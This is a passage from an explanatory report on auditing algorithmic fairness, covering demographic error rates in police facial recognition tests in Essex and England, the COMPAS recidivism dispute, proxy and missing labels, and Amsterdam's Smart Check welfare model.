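The FPIR is a false positive rate that counts each search as one case. A search of 180,000 photographs has 180,000 chances to produce a false match, so the FPIR depends on the size of the database. NPL assumes that when the rate is low, a database one tenth the size will have one tenth the FPIR.

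### How Cognitec's errors change with the threshold

NPL used Cognitec's software to run 3,513 searches of the first kind and 3,914 of the second. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold.

| Threshold | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White women | TPIR, Asian people | TPIR, Black people | TPIR, White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
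| 0.75 | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for White people. The standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%. That standard error is about twice what it would be if the searches were independent, because false matches cluster on particular people.

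The gap between Black and White women is too large to be chance, but its size as a ratio is very uncertain. In the test, searches for Black women returned false matches about 100 times as often as searches for White women (9.9% against 0.1%). But the average rate for White people and its standard error are both 0.04%, as happens when one person accounts for all the errors. One false match for a second White woman would have halved the ratio but left the difference at nearly 10 percentage points.

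At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives but missed more people. It failed to find 13% of the Black participants, 9% of the White participants and 2% of the Asian participants, and all these differences were significant. Black men had the highest miss rate, at 17%. Raising the threshold therefore replaced a gap that mainly affected Black women with one that mainly affected Black men. In its Idemia report, NPL reasons that a missed match has little effect on the person in the photograph, since the police carry on as if that person were not in the database. A missed match can, however, matter a great deal to the victim of the crime.

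The best compromise in the table is probably 0.85, where the overall FPIR is 0.2% and the TPIR is almost the same for Black and White people. The FPIR is still 1.2% for Black women and 0% for White people, but NPL considers this difference too small to be significant.

### Who ends up on the list of suspects

When police search a database for an unknown person, a false match harms someone whose photograph is already in it. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. The software had wrongly matched him to another person of South Asian heritage.

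False matches usually involve two people from the same group, so the list also depends on whose photographs the police search for. NPL estimated who would appear in the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70 if searches had the same mix of people as arrests in England and Wales. Black women would make up 9% of the false top matches but are only 1% of the arrests in NPL's figures. White men would make up 29% of the false matches and are 69% of the arrests. The estimate assumes that the database has equal numbers from all six groups. Real custody records contain far more White men, so the imbalance would probably be smaller in practice.

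### Why the police reversed a higher threshold

The Guardian and the newsroom Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had learned in September 2024 of the bias in the national database's software. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

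That drop doesn't show how many correct matches the police lost, because a possible match can be the wrong person. At a threshold of 0.70 in NPL's test, a third of the searches for people who were not in the database returned a possible match. Before reversing the order, the police should have checked how many of the lost leads would have identified the right person. The result might not have favored the higher threshold. Crime scene images are often much worse than NPL's photographs, so a high threshold probably loses more correct matches in real investigations than the table shows.

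### Comparing products at similar false positive rates

Different algorithms score on different scales. Cognitec's thresholds in the test ran from 0.70 to 0.90, and Idemia's ran into the thousands. Using one product's threshold for another is an easier mistake to make when their scales look alike. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners noticed that Essex Police had planned to set Corsight's threshold "at 0.6 or above". That figure came from NPL's test of NEC, a different product.

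A similar problem can arise between versions of the same product. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) notes that the Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.55 in its trials from 2016 to 2019. NPL later found that NEC's software produced disproportionately many false matches for Black people at 0.56 and 0.58. The centre concludes that the software would have worked less well for Black people than for White people in the trials. This is plausible, but the trials used earlier versions of the software, on which a score of 0.55 may have meant something different.

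The evaluator can avoid the problem by matching operating points. The next table compares three products at thresholds where their overall FPIRs are fairly close.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 | Corsight at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material | Photographs | Photographs | Video |
| Overall FPIR | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
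| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Overall TPIR | 99.0% | 100.0% | 95.4% |

Black women have the highest FPIR with all three products, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups is 3 points for Idemia and 9.9 for Cognitec. Idemia's overall FPIR is a little lower, which slightly favors it in this comparison. But even at a threshold where Idemia's overall FPIR is 5%, almost twice Cognitec's, Idemia's gap is 5.9 points. At a looser setting, Idemia has an overall FPIR of 10% and a gap of 8 points, while Cognitec has an overall FPIR of 13% and a gap of 37 points.

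Idemia does better on these figures, but the reports include no test of the difference between the gaps. In the table, the gap between Black and White women is 9.8 points for Cognitec and 2.7 for Idemia, a difference of 7.1. NPL gives no standard errors for Idemia at this threshold. If they are the same as at 5%, the difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points and falls just short of statistical significance. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, but it requires the individual results.

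Idemia has no such advantage in missed matches. At thresholds where the two products find about nine people in ten, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) ranges from 83% to 99% across the six groups with Cognitec and from 82% to 97% with Idemia. Cognitec misses Black men most often, while Idemia misses Black women most often. Both tests used the same people and photographs, so the photographs alone can't explain this difference.

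Corsight's results come from people walking down a busy street, so they can't be ranked against results from photographs. The fair comparison is with NEC's results, because Mansfield used the same videos. Overall, the two products performed almost identically, both with a TPIR of 94% at an FPIR of about 1.2%. The table shows the TPIR by group at stricter settings, where each product found 89% of people.

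| | NEC at 0.60 | Corsight at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 83% | 88% |
| Black men | 90% | 94% |
| Asian women | 91% | 89% |
| Asian men | 90% | 92% |
| White women | 89% | 89% |
| White men | 88% | 86% |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups is 8 points for both products, but NEC's software missed Black women most often, while Corsight's missed White men most often. A buyer who saw only the gap would not know that the products treated groups differently.

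### When the difference and the ratio disagree

People often want a single number for how unequally each product treats groups, and which number they choose can decide the result of the comparison, as NPL's figures for Idemia at four thresholds show.

| Overall FPIR | Highest group | Lowest group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.5 points | 4.8 |
| 2% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 3.0 points | 4.8 |
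| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 5.9 points | 2.8 |
| 10% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 8.1 points | 2.1 |

The software is fairest at the strictest of these settings if fairness is measured by the difference between groups' false match rates, but fairest at the loosest if it is measured by their ratio, even though every group has far more false matches there. If the four rows were four products, the two measures would disagree about whether the first or the last was fairer.

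The difference between two groups' false match rates is more useful for estimating harm, since it gives the number of extra false matches per 100 searches. The ratio is more useful when errors are very rare. If one group has a false match in 10,000 comparisons and another has one in a million, the difference is under a hundredth of a percentage point, but a system that makes millions of comparisons will produce false matches 100 times as often for the first group. NIST works with rates this low, so its 2019 report expressed the gaps as ratios.

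A ratio is undefined when the lowest rate, its divisor, is zero, as it was for White men with Cognitec at 0.80. This is another reason to publish every group's rate.

### What a perfect score can prove

Idemia's software made no errors at any threshold from 3052 to 3981, since the highest score for a wrong match was 3051 and the lowest for a correct match was 3981. NPL considers the software equitable at these settings because no group had any errors.

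The result covers only 60 Black women. By the rule of three, up to 5% of Black women could still be prone to false matches at the same threshold. NPL also found the range from the scores in this test. With more people, the highest wrong score would probably rise and the lowest right score would probably fall, so the perfect range would shrink or vanish. Testing a threshold of 3500 on new people would give better evidence.

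A larger database would also make false positives more likely. The Police National Database has millions of custody photographs. By NPL's rule, searching a database 50 times as large as the one in the test would produce about 50 times as many false positives at the same threshold, as long as the rate stayed low.

The photographs were also easy to match. Staff usually retook a picture if it was blurred or the person's eyes were shut. Most faces were large and turned toward the camera, and the search and database photographs were taken at most a day or two apart. Mansfield warns that lower-quality images may give worse results, and that the study couldn't measure the effect of aging. Police often have to compare a poor image with a custody photograph taken years earlier.

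A test that every product passes can't rank them. Without a threshold, NEC and Idemia put the right person first in every search, and Cognitec did so in 3,510 of 3,513. NPL therefore also tried thresholds that would be impractical in normal use. When it raised Idemia's until the software found only 90% of people overall, the software found 82% of Black women and 97% of Asian men. At normal settings, it still recognized the Black women it had missed, but by a smaller margin. They might be the first people it missed if the photographs were worse, though only a test on worse photographs could confirm this.

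### Why "not significant" is a poor test of fairness

In its first three reports, NPL counted a system as equitable if the groups had equal error rates, if the differences were not statistically significant, or if the differences had no real consequences for people. The second criterion is the weakest, because a system can meet it when the test is too small to detect a gap.

In the Corsight test, nearly everyone walked past the cameras ten times, so the number of false alerts in each group can be worked out from NPL's average rates.

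| Threshold | False alerts | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 30 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 27 |
| 50 | 21 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 55 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Black people made up 28% of the participants and had most of the false alerts at every threshold. The gap is significant at a threshold of 50 but not at 55, so NPL calls the software equitable at 55. But only three people had false alerts at 55, and one of them, a Black woman, had five of the seven alerts. Three people are too few to show whether the gap found at 50 persists at 55.

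NEC's results were similar. At a threshold of 0.60, too few people had false matches for Mansfield to find a significant difference. At 0.56, 33 people had false matches (22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White), and the difference was significant. Mansfield concluded that the software was equitable at 0.60 and above, but still sensibly advised the police to stay in that range where possible so that false matches would be rare for everyone.

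The criterion about consequences is better because it can include a limit. In the Corsight report, NPL uses College of Policing guidance, which suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist (the set of photographs that a live system searches for) should set off a false alert. NPL applies the limit only where a gap is significant, but applying it to every group and including the uncertainty would be more informative.

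At a threshold of 55, Black women had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.83% with the full database. This scales down to 0.083%, or 1 in 1,200, for a watchlist of 18,000, which meets the limit. But the standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be around 1 in 400, which would exceed the limit. With a watchlist of 1,800, the estimate is 1 in 12,000, and even the upper end of the interval is about 1 in 4,000. The test supports using this threshold with the small watchlist, but is too imprecise to show whether the large one meets the limit.

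### The field trial in Essex

Essex Police also commissioned the University of Cambridge to run a trial of Corsight's software. The Essex Police website lists the report as *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, dated March 2026. According to Wilding and Booth, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford while the cameras were in use. The software was significantly more likely to recognize Black participants than others, and it recognized men more often than women.

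False matches were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants. If each false match had a one in four chance of involving a Black person, four or more of the six would do so about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with NPL's results at lower thresholds.

The table compares the two studies.

| | Cambridge | NPL |
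|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 extras and police cadets |
| Setting | Live cameras in Chelmsford, 2025 | Recorded video from London and Cardiff, 2022 |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 51% | 89% |
| Correct matches | Significantly more for Black participants | 91% of Black, 91% of Asian and 88% of White participants; not significant |
| People with false matches | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3 at threshold 55, of whom 2 were Black |

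The tests differ most in how many people the software found. NPL's videos were recorded on bright, sunny days, the watchlist photographs were taken on the same day, and staff had told participants not to look down at their phones. Conditions in Chelmsford must have been harder in some way, because the software missed half the people on the watchlist. Missing that many leaves more room for groups to differ, as raising the threshold did in the Cognitec test.

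The studies may also have tested different versions of the software. By November 2025 the supplier had adjusted it in response to the Cambridge results, according to the minutes of the Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex. The committee suggested that the police bring the two research teams together to find out why their results differed.

The two sets of results conflict less than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest. In NPL's test, the software recognized 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of White men. NPL tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together and got a p-value of 0.15. But comparing only these two groups, with NPL's method for pairs and its published standard errors, gives a gap of 7.8 points with an interval of about 3 to 13. The p-value is about 0.002, or 0.04 after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 possible pairs.

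The schedule may explain part of that gap. More Black participants attended on July 28 than on other days, and the software did best that day, with a TPIR of 93% compared with 84% on the worst day. NPL could check this by comparing Black and White men within each day. The schedule probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because NEC's software processed the same videos and recognized Black men only 2 points more often than White men.

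Together, the studies make it likely that Corsight's software recognizes Black men on a watchlist more often than White men, at least in some conditions. They also suggest that its rare false alerts fall disproportionately on Black people. Neither study can establish why, though Wilding and Booth mention the possibility that the developer trained the algorithm too heavily on Black faces.

Higher accuracy can be a disadvantage to the group that gets it. Bland told Wilding and Booth that Black offenders who walk past the cameras in Essex are more likely to be identified than other offenders who do. If Black and White offenders are equally likely to be on the watchlist and to walk past, the police will catch a larger share of the Black offenders. But being recognized benefits a missing person whom the police want to protect.

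### How Essex Police read the two studies

Essex Police received the Cambridge results first and paused their use of the cameras. The NPL results arrived three months later. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* says the force drew on both studies and is confident that a threshold of 55 is equitable, "with no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes". It also says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge study, where four of the six people falsely identified were Black, or with the significant gap NPL found at thresholds of 50 and below.

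The two studies pointed toward different thresholds because they raised concerns about different errors. Cambridge suggested a threshold below 55, which should narrow the gap in correct matches. In NPL's test, the gap between Black and White men was 8 points at 55 and 5 points at 45. But NPL also found that false alerts became more common at lower thresholds, mostly among Black women.

The force asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to help interpret the results. Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional reason, and against setting it above 55 because the software would miss dangerous offenders more often. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points, but Taylor thought this might not be worth a 0.23-point increase in false alarms.

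The increase of 0.23 points fits NPL's results for a watchlist of 180,000 photographs. Essex's watchlists have about 2,300, so a lower threshold would add closer to 3 false alerts per 100,000 faces, far fewer than the figure suggested. The decision might still be the same. A public page on the Essex Police website also combines results for different watchlist sizes. It gives the risk of a false alert as less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one per 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. NPL's figure of 0.17% is for a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, and its figure of one in 57,000 is for a watchlist of 1,800.

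Essex Police resumed using live facial recognition cameras in April 2026. Under the force's procedure from that month, the threshold is ordinarily set at or above the level where tests detect no bias, but the authorizing officer can lower it with a written reason. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's announcement that the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match.

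By the rule of three, that puts the overall rate of false alerts below about 1 in 118,000, assuming the police recognized every false alert. If 3% of those faces belonged to Black people, the upper limit for them would be about 1 in 3,500. This is well within the national guidance, and it comes from real use rather than a test. The result can't show whether the software finds some groups on the watchlist more often than others, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert. Only a trial with known participants, like the two Essex commissioned, can measure that.

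## What audits of courts, hospitals and welfare offices show

Researchers running a staged trial know who walked past the camera, but auditors of a tool in use usually have to take their labels from the institution whose decisions they are studying. Police records show whom officers arrested, hospital accounts show whom doctors treated, and welfare files show whom the office investigated. Errors in those records can change a group's measured error rates, and even which of two tools looks fairer.

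### ProPublica's figures on COMPAS

In 2016, for the best-known audit of this kind, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched their scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. It found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. The label it used was a jail booking for a new offense within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

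COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and its developer labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated every score above 4 as a positive prediction. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which cover 7,214 defendants of all races.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| FNR | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
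| PPV | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |

The FPR gap is 21 points, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 25. The FNR gap is 20 points in the other direction, with an interval of 16 to 23, so chance can't explain either gap.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measures. Northpointe compared outcomes among defendants given the same label. Among those labeled higher-risk, about 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, so the label predicted rearrest roughly equally well for both groups. Overall accuracy was also similar, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

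Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as positive inflated the FPR. It did, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the FPR was still higher for Black defendants (16%) than for white defendants (5%). The gap fell from 21 percentage points to 11, while the ratio rose from about two to about three.

ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing the test from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looks very different to a defendant it wrongly marks as a future criminal. Chouldechova's equation shows that both sets of figures can be correct because the base rates differ.

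One of ProPublica's counterarguments was wrong, however. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, because the likelihood ratio (the true positive rate divided by the FPR) was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But the likelihood ratio only measures how much a higher score multiplies a defendant's prior odds of rearrest. For Black defendants, those odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, a 63% chance. For white defendants, the prior odds were 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, a 59% chance. White defendants with a higher score were therefore slightly less likely to be rearrested than Black defendants with one, even though the score raised their odds by a larger factor.

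ProPublica found that, among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Northpointe found that the label predicted rearrest about equally well for both races. By Northpointe's own standard, the score was less consistent between men and women than between races. Among defendants rated high-risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County didn't use.

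### What the corrected data change

Both sides used the same faulty data file, in which ProPublica had kept rearrested defendants whose records covered less than two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* removed those 998 people and recalculated the results.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
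| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false negative rates barely changed, so the mistake weakened Northpointe's evidence more than ProPublica's. Northpointe didn't notice the mistake either. In the corrected data, about half of the people labeled higher-risk were not rearrested.

The correction also makes it harder to call the PPVs equal. The gap was 3.8 points in the original file. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives it a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points, which would make it significant, but treating the white defendants' rate as known without error produces almost exactly that interval. Allowing for sampling error in both groups widens it to between just below zero and 7.7 points. In the corrected file the gap is about 6 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 10, so a higher-risk label was a somewhat stronger sign of rearrest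 for Black defendants. This doesn't prove that COMPAS was lenient toward them, because a PPV averages over everyone above the threshold and rearrest depends on the police as well as the defendant.

### When the label stands in for something else

A proxy label is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one people care about. Rearrest is a proxy for crime. When two groups are policed unequally, as in the earlier example, using rearrest as the label can make their FPRs appear to differ when they don't.

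Policing can also affect the information that goes into a score. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works through an invented case in which 3% of each of two groups will commit a violent crime. The classifier counts ten risk factors and catches the same share of violent people in both groups, but peaceful people in the heavily policed group have more risk factors on file. The PPV is above 50% in the less policed group and 11% in the heavily policed group, so the FPR is at least eight times as high in the heavily policed group. The labels are correct and the gap in FPR is real. An auditor who saw only the error rates couldn't tell whether policing had distorted the labels, the risk factors or both.

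The standard example in medicine is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts that the algorithm predicted each patient's future costs instead of medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Selecting patients by need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

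An auditor with only cost records could have found little wrong with this algorithm, because it predicted costs well. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had data on patients' health. When they trained a model to predict health instead of costs, the gap between Black and white patients shrank.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examined the case using 48,784 patient-years of synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had generated from the original records. A new model trained to predict cost made errors in the same places as the commercial score. This suggests that the choice of label caused the problem, rather than something specific to the company's software, although results from synthetic data may not hold for the original patients.

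### How label errors can reverse a comparison

Wrong labels can distort a comparison of two classifiers even when both are tested on the same people, because one classifier's predictions may match the errors more often than the other's. Suppose groups X and Y each have 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are ill. Doctors have diagnosed all 300 in X but only 200 in Y, so the records count the other 100 as healthy.

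Classifiers P and Q both wrongly flag 10% of the healthy people in each group and catch 80% of the diagnosed patients. They differ only on the 100 undiagnosed patients, of whom P flags 10 and Q flags 80.

| | P, true rate | P, in the records | Q, true rate | Q, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR in X | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| FPR in Y | 10% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| FNR in X | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
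| FNR in Y | 43% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Q treats the groups identically, while P misses 43% of the ill people in Y. But judged against the hospital's records, P appears to treat the groups identically and Q appears to have a 9-point gap in false positive rate. Doctors missed the 80 extra ill patients Q finds, so these patients are counted as false positives, and the hospital would reject the better classifier. A classifier trained on the same records is likely to resemble P, because it learns to classify such patients as healthy.

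Label errors can also hide an FPR gap. If a third classifier wrongly flagged 20% of healthy people in X and 10% in Y, and also flagged 90 of the undiagnosed patients, its recorded FPR would be 20% in both groups.

### People whose outcomes nobody knows

Some cases have no label. A court learns whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them, and a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem.

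Suppose 600 of the 1,000 defendants in each of two groups would not reoffend if released, and a tool flags 240 of those 600, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 40% in both groups. The court releases everyone in group X. In group Y it jails 200 of the people the tool flagged, including 120 who would not have reoffended. The records for Y then show 480 people who were released and did not reoffend, 120 of them flagged, so the measured FPR is 25% for Y and still 40% for X. The tool appears to make fewer false positive errors in Y because the court jailed some of the people it wrongly flagged there.

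Missing outcomes also favor the tool that an institution already uses. If the court jailed everyone its current tool flagged, none of that tool's false positives would appear in the records, so its recorded FPR would be zero. Suppose a rival tool also has a true FPR of 40%, but shares only half of its false positives with the current tool. The other 120 would be among the 360 released non-reoffenders, so the rival's recorded FPR would be 33%.

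Whether a model fitted to such records works for everyone depends on how the institution chose its cases. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the choice depended only on people's recorded characteristics and group, the best predictor that uses both for the selected cases is also the best for the rest. This may not hold if the choice also depended on the outcome, for example because a judge noticed something about defendants that predicts reoffending but isn't in the file.

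### Group membership guessed from names and addresses

Lenders and insurers often don't know their customers' race, and US rules generally bar lenders from asking except for mortgages. When race is unknown, auditors estimate it from names and addresses. The usual method starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in a given neighborhood. The estimated chance that someone there with that surname is Black is then 80%. A newer version also uses first names.

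*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested the newer version on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. The paper reports 74% accuracy for Black voters, but this is in effect a PPV, the share of people labeled Black who are Black. Of the voters who said they were Black, the method labeled 65% as Black and 32% as white.

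Wrong guesses about people's race mix the groups, which tends to shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose a classifier's false positive rate is 30% for Black people and 10% for everyone else. With North Carolina's mix of correct and incorrect guesses, the rate would appear to be 25% for people labeled Black and 12% for people labeled white, a gap of 13 points instead of 20. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the classifier's errors.

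That assumption often fails, because the guess depends on the address and the outcome may too. Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average car insurance premium for that voter's zip code, age group and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' average was $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing alone would have reduced the difference to $1.71, but with guessed race it was $3.42. The difference between Hispanic and white voters was $3.55 with self-reported race and $3.32 with guessed race. An auditor who has only guesses of race can't assume the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured one. The method may also be unfair to a classifier that relies heavily on addresses when a rival doesn't, since their errors will be related to the guesses in different ways.

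### Amsterdam's welfare model before the pilot

From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The city had its residents' demographic data and its own caseworkers' results, and it strongly wanted to avoid a scandal. It gave data to journalists, whose findings appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

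The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted the label was open to interpretation. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality.

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model. The FNRs follow from its other figures.

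| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| FNR | 41% | 56% |
| PPV | 66.7% | 60.4% |

Much as with COMPAS, the group with the higher recorded base rate has the higher FPR, the lower FNR and a slightly higher PPV. The city chose to equalize the second row, the "false positive share", because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The gap in that share is 4 points, compared with 18 for the FPR. The share looks more equal because only 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were truly negative, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. It is a reasonable measure of a group's total burden, but not of an honest applicant's chance of a needless investigation.

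The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed the weight of each case in the training data. Applications that had needed investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less otherwise. The city reversed this weighting for applications that had not needed investigation. This nearly equalized the false positive share by nationality, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap by nationality in the share of flags that were wrong.

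### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

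Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low because the model had learned from data in which most cases were positive. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points, which excludes zero. Women would be "22% more likely" to be wrongly flagged in both cases, so the ratio alone can't show whether chance could explain the gap. Lighthouse Reports has published the underlying counts, which makes a proper test possible.

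The public record still does not reflect the result. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it ended the project.

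### Comparing a tool with the people it would replace

Before the pilot, Amsterdam did something unusual and measured its caseworkers' bias as well.

| Who screened the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | Men; nearly equal by nationality |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

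When the city dropped the model, it went back to a process with the same kinds of bias that the model had shown in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back was also a decision. The model's bias was not a sufficient reason to choose caseworkers who were biased too, but the city may still have been right to drop the model, since it cost money and brought no clear improvement.

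The accounts disagree about whether the pilot itself included a comparison. Pulitzer Center reports that a human also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no comparison was possible. Both could be partly right. According to the register, employees checked the applications that the model flagged, and others handled the rest and could still refer them for investigation. But decisions by people who already know the model's result don't provide an independent comparison.

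Most audits have no human baseline. ProPublica and Northpointe argued over COMPAS without showing how often judges would have misjudged the same defendants on their own, so their figures can't show whether Broward County's courts would have been fairer without the score.

Courts do offer one way to make that comparison, because some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with a lenient judge who releases, for example, 90 of 100 defendants. They remove the 10 whom the classifier considers riskiest and count the rearrests among the remaining 80. They then compare this number with the rearrests under a stricter judge who released 80 of 100. Every outcome they need is on record. The method works only if the judges had similar defendants, as they do when a court assigns cases at random, and it can't test the classifier on people whom even the lenient judge jailed.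 Using it to compare error rates by group would also require many cases from each group.

A welfare office can make a better comparison by having a caseworker and the model each screen every application without seeing the other's answer. Investigators would then check every application that either one flagged, without knowing which one flagged it, plus a random sample of the rest. Since caseworkers flag few applications, the office should set the model's threshold so that it flags the same number.

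### Two audits from 2026

Many US insurers require a doctor to get approval before a costly treatment. The company Anterior sells a tool that either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the tool's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and published the confidence intervals.

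| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |

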